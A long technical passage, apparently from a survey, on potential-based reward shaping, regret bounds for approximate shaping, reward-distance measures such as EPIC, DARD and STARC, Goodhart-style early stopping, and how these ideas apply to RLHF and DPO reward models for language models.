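Much of the argument about shaping does not depend on who is right. The theorem ranks behaviour regardless of what drives it, so a network that walks to G out of habit ranks the same as one that wants the reward. The baseline result goes further because it concerns the weight changes themselves. With the same starting weights and full returns, shaping leaves the average update unchanged, whatever that update teaches the network to pursue. But a real run makes noisy updates with an imperfect critic, and both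 the noise and the critic's errors depend on the potential. The objection is therefore right on one point, that having the same optimal policies does not guarantee that a shaped agent will end up behaving like an unshaped one.

### Which of several good policies an agent learns

A second argument is that a task can have many optimal policies, so shaping can affect which one an agent learns even if the agent becomes optimal. Suppose an agent can reach a goal from S in two moves, through either L or M, for a reward of 1. A Q-learner starts with a table of zeros, replaces each entry with its new estimate, always picks the highest entry and breaks ties at random. Without shaping, it is equally likely to settle on either route. Now let Φ(L) = 0.5 and every other potential be zero. The first move to L earns 0.45, after which the agent never tries M again. It settles on M only if it happens to choose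 M in both of its first two episodes, so it learns the route through L three times out of four. If instead Φ(M) = −0.5 and every other potential is zero, it always learns the route through L.

Both routes are optimal, so the theorem holds. The choice matters only if something changes after training. If the floor at L later becomes slippery, the agents that settled on L will be worse off. A network might also have learned a broader habit, such as keeping left, that carries over to buildings it wasn't trained in.

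A potential can influence the choice between the two routes only through the noise, errors and limited exploration of actual training. An agent that computed the exact average policy gradient from full returns would make the same updates with or without shaping, and so reach the same policy. An agent that gets a bonus for keeping its choices random has a single best policy, which uses both routes equally, and Skalse and Abate's result shows that shaping does not change it.

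There is strong evidence that the choice of potential matters when training stops before the agent is optimal. In Cart Pole, shifting the potential by a constant made the difference between balancing the pole well and barely balancing it at all. In the grid with the wall, agents reached the goal with one choice of potential, while some went round in circles with another.

There is much less evidence about choices between equally good policies. The closest case is Jeon and colleagues' running robot, where agents reached broadly similar returns in all three conditions. Those trained without shaping ran with their legs turned inwards and often fell in fast turns, and both kinds of shaping corrected this. The average body height was 0.596 metres with direct terms and 0.639 metres with potentials. However, these agents were not shown to be optimal, and the hidden reward from γ = 1 may have contributed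 to the difference. The lava and wall experiments tested agents on new maps, but every training episode also used a new map of the same kind, and the agents differed in how often they succeeded.

The claim that an exact potential could affect how a fully trained network behaves in unfamiliar situations is therefore an inference from small examples and from how these algorithms work. Testing it would require agents trained with and without shaping that perform equally well in training, and an environment in which their learned behaviour leads to different results.

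## Shaping terms that are only approximately potential differences

Few shaping terms in working programs are exact potential differences. Jeon and colleagues deliberately trained their running robot with the wrong discount factor. Clipping, stale potentials and running normalisation cause unintended errors. The agents in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, for example, learned from normalised rewards, so shaping matched a change of starting values only approximately. The converse of the 1999 theorem implies that any such error could change the best policy in some task. But a small error on each move can do only limited harm, and the limit is simple to calculate.

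### What a residual can cost

Take a shaping term F and any bounded potential Φ that is zero at terminal states. The residual of a move is the part of F that the potential difference leaves over:

e(s, a, s') = F(s, a, s') − [γΦ(s') − Φ(s)]

Let ε be the largest absolute residual on any move the agent can make. A policy that is optimal for the shaped reward then has a regret of at most 2ε/(1 − γ), where regret is the task return the agent loses by following this policy instead of one that is optimal for the task.

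1. The potentials cancel along every trajectory. The shaped return of a policy π is therefore J(π) − c + E(π), where J(π) is its task return, c is the average potential of the start states, and E(π) is the expected discounted sum of the residuals.
2. No residual is larger than ε, so E(π) lies between −ε/(1 − γ) and ε/(1 − γ).
3. Let π∗ be optimal for the task and π' for the shaped reward. The shaped return of π' is at least that of π∗, and c is the same for both. So J(π∗) − J(π') ≤ E(π') − E(π∗) ≤ 2ε/(1 − γ).

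In *STARC*, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) prove these steps as separate lemmas that hold for any two policies. If the shaped reward ranks π₂ at least as high as π₁, switching from π₁ to π₂ lowers task return by at most 2ε/(1 − γ). The bound therefore also limits how much an agent's task return can fall during training, even if the agent never reaches an optimal policy.

The condition on terminal states matters here too. If the goal has a potential of k, each transition from the goal to itself has a residual of (1 − γ)k, and the discounted sum of these residuals is k. This is another form of the boundary error from the section on discounting.

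### The forward bonus again

The bonus of 0.5 for each step towards the goal made the agent in the corridor loop forever. Potentials that match the bonus exactly on the two forward moves leave an error of 0.355 on the step back. Spreading the error over all three moves makes the largest error smaller. With Φ(G) = 0, the largest error is smallest when Φ(A) ≈ −0.93 and Φ(B) ≈ −0.67.

| Move | Bonus | Potential difference | Residual |
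|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| B to A | 0 | −0.17 | 0.17 |
| B to G | 0.5 | 0.67 | −0.17 |

No potential can make every residual smaller in size than 0.355/2.09 ≈ 0.17. For any potential, 0.9 times the residual from A to B, plus the residual from B to A, minus 0.19 times the residual from B to G, equals 0.355, and the absolute values of these three coefficients sum to 2.09.

With ε ≈ 0.17, the bound on regret is about 3.4. The agent loses 0.9, which is the entire optimal return from A, so the bound holds in this case but is too loose to be useful.

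The bound is loose because it assumes that the shaped agent gains ε and the task's best policy loses ε on every step forever. The looping agent does gain 0.17 on every step, for a total of 1.70, but the direct route takes only two moves, and their residuals nearly cancel, leaving 0.02. The residuals therefore favour looping by 1.68 rather than 3.4. Looping needs only 0.9 of that to overtake the direct route. The other 0.78 is its winning margin under the shaped reward, 2.63 to 1.85, and doesn't reduce the task return any further.

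### When the best policy is sure to survive

A policy that always takes the same action at B either finishes or loops, so its regret from A is either 0 or 0.9. If the bound is below 0.9, an agent that is optimal for the shaped reward must finish. Cutting the bonus to 0.1 cuts ε to 0.034 and the bound to 0.68, so the best policy survives. (A policy that sometimes turns back can't be optimal for the shaped reward either, because turning back every time would then be optimal too.)

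This argument covers bonuses up to about 0.13, while the true limit in the corridor is about 0.27. In a large task, the best policy may be only slightly better than the next best, and then the bound rarely proves that the best policy remains optimal. The bound still limits the loss, which is usually what the designer cares about.

### Long horizons

The factor 2/(1 − γ) is 20 when γ is 0.9, 200 when it is 0.99 and 2,000 when it is 0.999. To guarantee a regret below 0.1, the designer needs residuals below 0.005, 0.0005 and 0.00005 respectively.

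This growth can harm a real agent's performance. Suppose the residual is 0.01 for each of the two moves between A and B and −0.01 for entering G, with no other shaping. Each residual is one hundredth the size of the goal reward. With γ = 0.9, looping forever is worth 0.1 and finishing is worth about 0.9. With γ = 0.99, looping is worth 1.00 and finishing is worth 0.99, so the agent never finishes.

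The sign of the residual matters as well as its size. If it were 0.01 from A to B and −0.01 from B to A, a lap with γ = 0.99 would earn only 0.0001, and endless laps would be worth 0.005. The bound does not account for this cancellation because it uses only the largest residual.

A common mistake is to use Φ(s') − Φ(s) with a discounting agent, which leaves a residual of (1 − γ)Φ(s') at each step. If every potential lies between 0 and M, the discounted residuals of any policy add up to between 0 and M, because the factor 1 − γ cancels. The regret is therefore at most M for any discount factor, even one close to 1. In the corridor, this bound is enough to show that the mistake is harmless when Φ(B) is below 0.9, though the true limit is about 2.1.

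### Splitting a reward in two

Jenner and colleagues minimise a weighted sum of squared residuals instead of the largest residual. They give each move a positive weight. When all states have equal weight, they define the divergence of a reward at a state as the total weighted reward on moves out of the state minus γ times the total weighted reward on moves into it. They prove that any reward on a finite graph splits uniquely into the sum of a potential difference and a remainder whose divergence is zero at every state. The remainder has the smallest weighted sum of squares of all rewards that differ from the original by a potential difference, so it can be found by least squares.

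The Helmholtz decomposition does the same for forces in space, splitting a suitable vector field into a gradient and a part with zero divergence. In two dimensions, consider the force (5y, 10x), which did 5 joules of work per lap round a one-metre square. It can be split into (7.5y, 7.5x), which is the gradient of 7.5xy, and (−2.5y, 2.5x), which pushes objects round the origin. The gradient does no work over a full lap, so the rotating part does all 5 joules.

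In the corridor, the remainder of the forward bonus is mostly a flow round the loop between A and B. With equal weights, and with Φ(G) held at zero, it is 0.173 from A to B, 0.192 from B to A and −0.037 from B to G. At A, the outgoing reward of 0.173 equals 0.9 times the incoming 0.192, so the divergence is zero. (Jenner and colleagues let Φ(G) vary, which may put some of the remainder on the goal's move to itself.)

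The split depends on how the moves are weighted. Researchers often have to estimate the fit from recorded moves, which in effect weights each move by how often it appears. If the recorded agent usually headed for the goal, the step back from B to A might get only a hundredth of the weight of the others.

| How the potential is fitted | A to B | B to A | B to G | Root-mean-square residual | Largest residual |
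|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest worst case | 0.170 | 0.170 | −0.170 | 0.170 | 0.170 |
| Least squares, equal weights | 0.173 | 0.192 | −0.037 | 0.151 | 0.192 |
| Least squares, step back at 1/100 | 0.003 | 0.352 | −0.001 | 0.025 | 0.352 |

These three descriptions of the same bonus differ only by potential differences, so an agent trained on the task reward plus any of them loops forever. The average residual in the last row is only 0.025, however, and it would be smaller if the step back were rarer in the data. In general, a move with a share p of the total weight can have a residual of up to r/√p, where r is the root-mean-square residual. An agent in training seeks moves with high reward, and may end up constantly making a move that is rare in the data.

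Equal weights avoid this problem only when the moves can be counted. Jenner and colleagues point out that in continuous spaces, a uniform weighting depends on how the designer describes the states. For instance, giving equal weight to equal ranges of speed gives unequal weight to equal ranges of kinetic energy.

### EPIC

Researchers also want to compare whole rewards, such as a learned reward with the one it should match. Training an agent on each is slow, and a poor result may be the fault of the training rather than the reward. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed a distance that needs no training, called Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, or EPIC. It first replaces each reward R with a standard version,

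C(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + E[γR(s', A, S') − R(s, A, S') − γR(S, A, S')],

where S and S' are states and A is an action, all drawn independently at random. If ρ is the correlation between the two standard versions over a sample of moves, the distance is √((1 − ρ)/2). It is 0 for a perfect match, about 0.71 for unrelated rewards and 1 for opposite ones.

The formula removes any potential difference. If m is the average potential, a jump from s to a random state has an average shaping reward of γm − Φ(s). In the brackets, the average for s' cancels γΦ(s'), the average for s cancels −Φ(s), and the last term removes the remaining constants. Positive scaling doesn't change correlation, so rewards that differ only by positive scaling and a potential difference are at distance zero.

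EPIC also comes with a bound. If π_A and π_B are optimal for rewards R_A and R_B, the regret of π_B under R_A is at most

16K‖R_A‖ D/(1 − γ),

where D is the EPIC distance and ‖R_A‖ measures the size of the reward. K is the greatest factor by which either policy, at any time step, makes a move more often than it appears in the sample. If the sample covers all triples of state, action and next state equally, K is at most the number of triples. That is 40,000 for a 10 by 10 grid with four actions, which makes the guarantee very weak.

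In practice, EPIC often does better than its bound suggests. Gleave and colleagues tested it in a maze where a point must go around a wall to reach a goal. A reward fitted to labelled examples was at a distance of 0.036 from the true reward, and agents trained on it scored −5.5, close to the −5.2 of agents trained on the true reward. Two rewards inferred by adversarial inverse reinforcement learning were at distances of 0.57 and 0.78, and their agents scored −27 and −31. Gleave and colleagues also searched directly for the rescaled and reshaped version of one reward that lies nearest to the other, a method more like the residual. The search was slow, and on another task it gave a distance of 0.58 between two equivalent rewards instead of 0.

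They designed one more reward, "Mirage", to fool these methods. It matches the true reward everywhere except near one distant spot, where it gives a higher reward than the goal. The spot is across the wall from the agent, away from the best route to the goal. Mirage's distance from the true reward was 0.017 when measured on random moves, less than that of any learned reward, and 0.00005 when measured on an expert's moves. Agents trained on it nevertheless scored −30. Measured on a mixture of random and expert moves, the distance rose to 0.40, because the mixture reached the distant spot more often. Mirage has a small average error but a disastrous worst case, like the rare step back in the corridor.

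Another weakness of EPIC is that it compares rewards for impossible moves. In the corridor, no agent can jump from A to G, so raising the reward for that jump from 1 to a million has no effect on any agent. Yet the EPIC distance between the original and changed rewards is 0.70, almost the same as for unrelated rewards, when states are drawn uniformly and the sample is the four possible moves. Gleave and colleagues included impossible moves on purpose, because a move that is impossible in training may be possible after deployment. But a network that learns a reward has no examples of impossible moves, so its output for them may be arbitrary.

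### DARD

The Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance, or DARD, tries to avoid impossible moves. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, replace the random states with states that a model of the environment predicts:

C(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + E[γR(s', A, S'') − R(s, A, S') − γR(S', A, S'')]

S' is now a state the agent could reach from s, and S'' is one it could reach from s'. The last step is the same as in EPIC.

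In tests on a simulated robot arm, an agent trained on a reward fitted to labelled examples scored 82, while one trained on a reward learned from pairwise comparisons scored 33. On random moves, the EPIC distances of these rewards from the true reward were 0.182 and 0.165 respectively, so EPIC ranked the worse reward as better. DARD ranked them correctly, with distances of 0.050 and 0.064. In a second environment, where an agent had to dodge bouncing balls, the test reward was correct on possible moves and random noise on impossible ones. Its distance from the true reward was 0.64 under EPIC and zero under DARD.

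DARD has no published regret bound. Wulfe and colleagues report that it works badly when all the actions available from a state earn nearly the same reward, as with a robot that has short time steps and a smooth reward. The comparison then depends mostly on noise in the reward model.

DARD also doesn't exclude every impossible move. In the last term of its formula, S'' is reachable from s' but may not be reachable from S'. In the corridor, for the move from B to G, S' may be A while S'' is G, so the formula includes the jump from A to G. If the actions at B are equally likely, raising the reward for that jump to a million produces a DARD distance of 0.84, even larger than under EPIC. Skalse and colleagues add that the transformed reward may not rank policies as the original does, and that applying the transformation twice can give a different result from applying it once.

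### STARC

Skalse and colleagues propose Standardised Reward Comparison (STARC), a family of distances between reward functions in one environment with given transition probabilities. Each distance is calculated in three steps.

1. Remove potential differences and S'-redistribution. One way is to pick any fixed policy π and replace each reward with E[R(s, a, S') − V^π(s) + γV^π(S')], where the average is over the outcomes of the action.
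2. Divide the result by its size, which removes positive scaling.
3. Measure the ordinary distance between the two results.

The new reward in the first step is the advantage of each action over the policy π. If π tosses a coin at B, the corridor gives:

| Reward | A to B | B to A | B to G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward | 0 | −0.16 | 0.16 |
| With a forward bonus of 0.2 | 0 | −0.04 | 0.04 |
| With a forward bonus of 0.5 | 0 | 0.14 | −0.14 |

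After division by size, the top two rows are identical and the bottom row is their exact opposite. The distance from the task reward is therefore zero for the bonus of 0.2 and the maximum possible for the bonus of 0.5, which matches how the agent behaves. The residual bound for the bonus of 0.2 is 1.36, which is too large to show that the bonus is harmless, because the bound does not depend on the task reward. The reward for jumping from A to G does not affect a STARC distance, because no action makes that jump.

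Skalse and colleagues prove that the distance gives both upper and lower bounds on regret. Suppose R₂ ranks policy π₂ at least as high as π₁. The loss under R₁ from switching from π₁ to π₂ is then at most U × (the gap between the best and worst policies' returns under R₁) × (the distance), where U depends on the environment but not on the rewards. For some such pair of policies, the loss is also at least a fixed fraction of this amount. Any other distance that gives both bounds can differ from STARC only by bounded factors. EPIC gives neither of these bounds. Its own upper bound on regret grows with the size of the reward, which can be inflated by assigning a million to an impossible transition, even though this changes no policy's return. EPIC also assigns a positive distance to the two rewards described in an earlier section, which rank policies identically in every environment.

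"STARC: A General Framework for Quantifying Differences Between Reward Functions" compares measures of the distance between rewards on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments. The correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the comparable version of STARC, or 0.873 with a different choice of norm. The results were less accurate in a continuous robot-arm task, where the distance had to be estimated from samples. The true reward and a version with random potential shaping should be at distance zero, but the estimate was 0.90. The estimate for the true reward and its negative was 1.71. The estimates ranked the test rewards correctly, but a designer could not have used them to confirm that a shaping term was exactly a potential difference.

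### Work since 2025

In *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) object that STARC requires a value function for each reward, which in a large environment can take nearly as much computation as the training STARC was meant to replace. They also point out that few of the transitions EPIC needs are ever available. A 10 by 10 grid has 10,000 pairs of states, but an agent that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400 different moves. Their Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance adds further averages to EPIC's formula so that it depends less on moves missing from the data. They tested it in seven domains, including *StarCraft II* and hospital records, and used it to identify agents from rewards inferred from their behaviour. Compared with the earlier distances, it rated rewards from the same agent as more alike and rewards from different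 agents as less alike.

Other researchers have designed comparisons of rewards for particular purposes. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) defines several distances, one of which is zero whenever two rewards have the same optimal policies in a given environment. This condition is weaker than STARC's and suits a designer who expects the agent to find an optimal policy. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) instead scores a reward by how well it reproduces a person's ranking of sets of trajectories. Potential differences don't affect the reward's ranking when the tasks never end and the sets being compared have the same distribution of start states. Gleave and colleagues had already found that start states matter for a distance based on the correlation between episode returns. If episodes can begin in two different states, large enough potentials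 in those states can change that distance to almost any value.

### How far to optimise a proxy

A shaped reward with a residual is a proxy for the task reward, as is a reward model trained on human judgements. Training on a proxy often improves the true return at first and later reduces it. Researchers call this Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that a measure tends to stop working once it becomes a target. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) derives a rule for when to stop training.

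They describe each policy by its discounted count of how often it takes each action in each state. A reward then corresponds to a direction in the space of counts, and training on that reward moves the counts in that direction as far as possible. After removing the parts of both rewards that can't affect the ranking of policies, they measure the angle θ between the proxy and the true reward. This angle is a STARC distance. The agent should stop at the first update for which

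(gain in proxy return)/(distance the counts move) < sin θ × (size of the proxy).

If an update moves the counts at an angle φ to the proxy, the left side equals cos φ times the size of the proxy. The true reward could be at an angle of up to φ + θ to the movement. The true return can't fall as long as φ + θ is at most 90 degrees, or equivalently, cos φ is at least sin θ.

An agent first moves straight towards the proxy, but changes direction when it reaches a limit, such as an action's probability falling to zero. Consider a single choice between three actions that each end the episode, with proxy rewards of 1, 0.8 and 0. The agent begins by choosing at random. It first shifts probability away from the third action and, once that action's probability reaches zero, from the second to the first. During this second shift, the proxy gain per unit of movement is 19% of its initial value, so the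 rule stops the agent there if θ is above about 11 degrees. The table shows the results for two possible true rewards, both within 22 degrees of the proxy.

| Policy | Proxy return | True rewards 0.8, 1, 0 | True rewards 1, 0.6, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three actions equally likely | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Third action eliminated (56%, 44%, 0%) | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Always the first action | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

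Stopping early prevents a fall of 0.09 when the true rewards are 0.8, 1 and 0, but makes the agent miss a gain of 0.18 when they are 1, 0.6 and 0. The rule uses no information that distinguishes these cases, so it is designed to protect against the worse one.

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule on grids, cliffs, trees and random environments. Without it, the true return fell at some point in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. The rule prevented every such fall, but stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The losses were smaller when θ was small. The rule therefore suits tasks where a fall would be much worse than a missed gain.

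It also needs an upper limit on θ, and gives no guarantee if the real angle is larger. A designer who knows the residual can calculate this limit. If the residual is a fifth of the size of the task reward, with both measured as above, the angle is at most 12 degrees. A limit for a learned reward can't be calculated this way, and Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from the amount of training data or from expert judgements of the true reward.

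## Reward models learned from human preferences

Nobody has written down the task reward for a helpful answer to a question, so developers of language models often fit a reward model to people's judgements and train on its scores. The 1999 theorem still applies to these reward models. Two that differ by a potential difference have the same best policies, but the theorem can't show that either one rewards what people want.

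### From comparisons to a reward

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) describes in three stages. Developers first fine-tune a language model on good example answers. They then have it write pairs of answers to each prompt, ask people which answer is better, and fit a reward model to the choices. Finally, they train the language model to maximise the reward model's score minus a penalty for drifting from the fine-tuned model, known as the reference model. The penalty keeps the language model close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate and stops it from giving the same high-scoring answer every time.

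The second stage needs an assumption about how people choose. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a person prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ for prompt x with probability

1/(1 + exp(r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁))),

where r is the reward. Only the difference between the two rewards matters. If one reward model gives two answers 2 and 1, and another gives them 7 and 6, both predict that people will prefer the first answer 73% of the time. No number of comparisons between answers to this prompt could tell the two models apart.

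They also train the same behaviour. The drift penalty is a weight β times the average of log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) over the answers the trained model writes, where π and π_ref are the probabilities that the trained and reference models give to an answer. Suppose β is 0.5 and the reference model gives the first answer 30% of the time and the second 70%.

| Chance of the first answer | Expected reward | Drift penalty | Total | Total with rewards 7 and 6 |
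|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% (reference model) | 1.30 | 0 | 1.30 | 6.30 |
| 76% | 1.76 | 0.22 | 1.54 | 6.54 |
| 100% | 2.00 | 0.60 | 1.40 | 6.40 |

The best policy gives the first answer 76% of the time under either reward model. Adding 5 to both answers' rewards raises every policy's total by 5, because the penalty depends only on the two models' probabilities and so doesn't change. The amount added can differ between prompts without changing the best policy, since the trained model can't choose its prompts. Developers often shift the rewards so that they average zero.

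The shift matters if someone uses the scores for another purpose. A filter that keeps every answer scoring above 3 would discard both answers under the first reward model and keep both under the second.

Multiplying the rewards by a positive constant changes the best policy here, although it does not in an ordinary task. Doubling the rewards to 4 and 2 has the same effect on the best policy as halving β, and raises the chance of the first answer from 76% to 96%. A wrong assumption about how noisy people's choices are rescales the fitted reward in the same way.

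### What comparisons of trajectories leave open

Skalse and colleagues worked out what human comparisons leave undetermined about the reward function in any finite decision process, assuming unlimited data. This depends on what people compare and whether they sometimes choose the worse option.

| What people compare | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|
| Fragments of trajectories, with Bradley–Terry noise | Rewards for impossible moves |
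| Complete trajectories, with the same noise | Potential differences whose potential is equal at all start states, and rewards for moves the agent can never reach |
| Gambles over complete trajectories, without noise | All of the previous row, and positive scaling |
| Complete trajectories, without noise | At least all of the previous row; the full list is unknown |

In the corridor, let Φ(B) = 0.5 and the other potentials be zero. Every complete trajectory from A has the same return as before, so comparing them can't reveal the shaping, though comparing fragments can. The move from A to B now earns 0.45 instead of 0, so a person whose choices followed the shaped reward would prefer that move to an empty fragment 61% of the time instead of 50%.

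In the second row, the potential must be equal at all start states because people also compare trajectories that begin in different start states. In RLHF, people normally compare answers to the same prompt. Each prompt is a separate start state and no comparison links one prompt to another, so the potential can take a different value at each. This gives the prompt-dependent amount mentioned earlier.

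Noisy choices can reveal more than perfect ones. If people make mistakes more often when two trajectories are close in value, their error rate shows how far apart the values are. Perfect choices show only the order of the trajectories, which isn't enough to choose between a safe action and a gamble. Inferring the gap from errors works only if the noise has exactly the assumed form and people judge each pair many times.

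### The drift penalty, one token at a time

A language model writes an answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the corresponding decision process, the state is the prompt and the tokens so far, and each action adds a token. A special end token ends the answer, and rewards are usually not discounted.

Now add Φ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward for each token, with a potential of zero for every finished answer.

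1. The potentials cancel along each answer, leaving −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the prompt alone.
2. The drift penalty is a sum over tokens of β log(π/π_ref). It contains no rewards, so shaping doesn't affect it.
3. The penalised return of every policy therefore falls by Φ(s₀), and the ranking stays the same.

The proof covers all policies, so it also holds for a network too small to represent the best one.

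When a language model is trained with a drift penalty, potential-based shaping is the only reward change that leaves the best policy unchanged. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q^*, rewrite the penalty as a fixed extra reward of β log π_ref for each token plus a bonus for keeping choices random. For agents with such a bonus, Skalse and colleagues proved that in discounted tasks only potential-based shaping and S'-redistribution leave the best policy unchanged. S'-redistribution does nothing here, because adding a given token to a text always produces the same next state, which leaves no alternative outcomes among which to redistribute reward.

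### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which the 2023 paper introduced, dispenses with the separate reward model by exploiting the prompt-dependent amount. The policy with the highest penalised return is

π∗(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β)/Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π∗(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x).

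Computing Z(x) requires summing a term for every possible answer. But β log Z(x) depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one answer's reward is subtracted from another's. Developers can therefore replace the reward in the Bradley–Terry formula with β log(π/π_ref) and train the language model directly to predict people's choices.

Rafailov and colleagues call two rewards equivalent if they differ by a function of the prompt, and prove that every class of equivalent rewards contains one of the form β log(π/π_ref). Each class contains only one such reward, because the probabilities for each prompt must add up to 1. In the example, this reward is 0.5 × log(0.76/0.3) = 0.46 for the first answer and 0.5 × log(0.24/0.7) = −0.54 for the second. The difference is still 1. Both values are 1.54 below the original rewards, and 1.54 is the highest total in the table of policies. In effect, DPO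 subtracts the optimal value of the prompt, which was also the best choice of potential in ordinary shaping.

The 2024 paper extends the equivalence to single tokens by allowing any potential difference. If V∗(s) is the best penalised return from state s, then

β log(π∗(a | s)/π_ref(a | s)) = r(s, a) + V∗(s') − V∗(s).

The left side is the reward that DPO implicitly gives to token a. The right side is the original reward, shaped with V∗ as the potential.

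Suppose the two answers are each two tokens long, and the first token determines which answer the agent gives. The first answer's original reward of 2 comes with its last token. After the first token, the agent is certain to receive this 2, so V∗ rises from 1.54 to 2 and the first token's reward is 0.46. The last token's reward is 2 + 0 − 2 = 0. DPO's reward is therefore entirely on the token that determined the answer, although people judged only whole answers.

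Rafailov and colleagues looked for this effect in a 2.8-billion-parameter model they had trained to summarise Reddit posts. They took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and changed the salary from 38,000 to 250,000 and "entry level" to "management". The token rewards changed at both errors but little elsewhere. This is an illustration with a few examples, and they call for larger tests.

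A language model computes a number, called a logit, for each possible next token and turns these numbers into probabilities. Adding the same amount to all the logits in a state does not change the probabilities. If the logits are interpreted as action values, this addition changes the implied rewards by a potential difference. The network's output can therefore contain any potential, and training on preferences never determines which one.

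### Potentials for finished answers

A designer might overlook the need to set the potential to zero at G in the corridor, but the same requirement is crucial in text generation. Each string of tokens is a separate state, so two different answers end in two different terminal states. If their potentials didn't have to be zero, any score for whole answers could be written as a potential difference by setting the potential of each finished answer to its score and every other potential to zero. A proof that relied on cancellation alone would then imply that adding any reward model's score leaves optimal behaviour unchanged, even if the model scores false answers above true ones.

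At least two recent methods have this problem. In *Preference Distillation via Value based Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Ko and colleagues (2025) train small language models with the help of a larger "teacher" model. They compute a value V for each state from the teacher's logits, add α(V(s') − V(s)) to the DPO reward, and cite the 1999 theorem to argue that the optimal policy stays the same.

Over a whole answer, these terms add up to α × (V(finished answer) − V(prompt)). Both answers in a comparison have the same prompt, so its value cancels, leaving α times the difference between the two final values.

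- If the final values are zero, the teacher's term vanishes from the training objective and has no effect.
- If they are not, the small model learns to favour answers with higher final values, on top of what people preferred.

Kwon and colleagues report consistent improvements for models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, which suggests that the final values weren't zero. The teacher may well have useful information about which answers are good. But in that case the method works by changing the optimal policy, and the theorem doesn't rule out a worse policy if the teacher is wrong.

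In *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Chu (2026) trains a small network to score whole answers and adds 0.3 times its score to that of a reward model. A penalty during training pushes the network's score towards a sum of potential differences over tokens. Chu argues in a proof sketch that this sum doesn't depend on the policy because it depends only on the first and last states. But the last state is the answer, which the policy chooses. Without discounting, every possible score has the required form, so the penalty rules nothing out. If the added network scored our two answers 0 and 5, the combined rewards would be 2 and 2.5, and the worse answer would get the higher reward.

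Chu reports a win rate of 90.8% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of how well models follow instructions, compared with 84.3% for the same training algorithm without the added score. This gain plausibly comes from the network improving the reward, since it learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. That would be a good result, but it would not show that the model learns the same task faster.

### Errors that no potential explains

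A reward model's error is its score minus the reward that people's considered judgement would give. A prompt with n possible answers has n errors, which form a potential difference only if they are all equal. If the reward model overrates one answer by e and is right about the rest, the best-fitting constant is e/n, which accounts for 1/n of the squared error. With a hundred answers, the other 99% is disagreement about which answer is better. The constant's share is the same on average when the errors are independent and similar in size.

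Suppose a reward model adds 0.01 for every word, and the second of our two answers is 150 words longer. After subtracting the bonus that both answers share, the scores are 2 and 2.5. With β = 0.5, the best policy gives the better answer only 14% of the time, compared with 30% for the reference model, so training on this reward makes the model worse. A constant bonus per word is like the bonus for every step a robot stays upright. Both do harm because the agent decides when to stop.

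A reward model can be very accurate on average and still do this kind of damage. Suppose every answer the reference model writes to a prompt deserves a reward of 1, except for one answer that deserves 0 and appears once in 10,000 times. The reward model scores the good answers correctly but gives the bad one 6. Its average error on the reference model's answers is 0.0006, and only about one pair of answers in 5,000 would contain the bad one. Yet the best penalised policy multiplies the odds of the bad answer by exp(5/0.5), about 22,000, and writes it 69% of the time.

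In general, an answer with probability p under the reference model starts to dominate once the reward model scores it above the others by about β log(1/p), which is 4.6 here. Doubling β to 1 would cut the chance of the bad answer to 1.5%. But the drift penalty does not distinguish discoveries from mistakes, because the reference model seldom gives either. In the first example, doubling β would also reduce the chance of the better answer from 76% to 54%.

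The regret bound for approximate potential differences doesn't help much, because it depends on the largest error on any move the agent can make, while a test on sample answers estimates the average error. Bahrpeyma names this kind of over-optimisation as the main risk of RLHF. Collecting new comparisons as the policy changes can reduce it, but then the language model has to learn from a changing reward, and the language model and reward model affect each other's training data.

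DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but its implicit reward can be just as wrong. Rafailov and colleagues tested this in 2024 by using beam search, which keeps several promising partial answers at each step, to find answers to which their summarising model gave a high probability. When the search kept five partial answers, GPT-4 preferred the model's summaries to the human-preferred ones 10 to 15 percentage points more often than without the search. When it kept more than five, the summaries became extremely long and the win rate fell, which the researchers interpreted as a sign of over-optimisation. Karwowski and colleagues found the same rise and fall in small decision processes where they knew the true reward.

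Researchers usually judge a learned reward by the agent that trained alongside it. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Duan and colleagues instead used learned rewards to train new agents from random starting weights, and showed that this can fail in both small tabular tasks and continuous control. Such a failure doesn't prove that the reward is wrong, however, because a bad potential can also stop an agent from learning in the time available.

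No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how much of the disagreement between real reward models is only shaping. For whole answers, a researcher could easily measure this by scoring the same answers with two models, subtracting each model's average score for each prompt, rescaling one model's scores to fit the other's, and checking how much disagreement remained. EPIC and STARC make similar corrections for decision processes in general. Even perfect agreement would not show that the models were right, because they would share any mistakes they made.

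### Learning the potential instead of the reward

In an August 2026 review, Bahrpeyma distinguishes adding to a task reward from replacing it. Shaping theorems assume that the task reward is still present for the shaped reward to agree with. In RLHF, the learned model replaces the task reward. Bahrpeyma therefore classes RLHF as "reward replacement", with no guarantee that it preserves the intended task, however well training goes.

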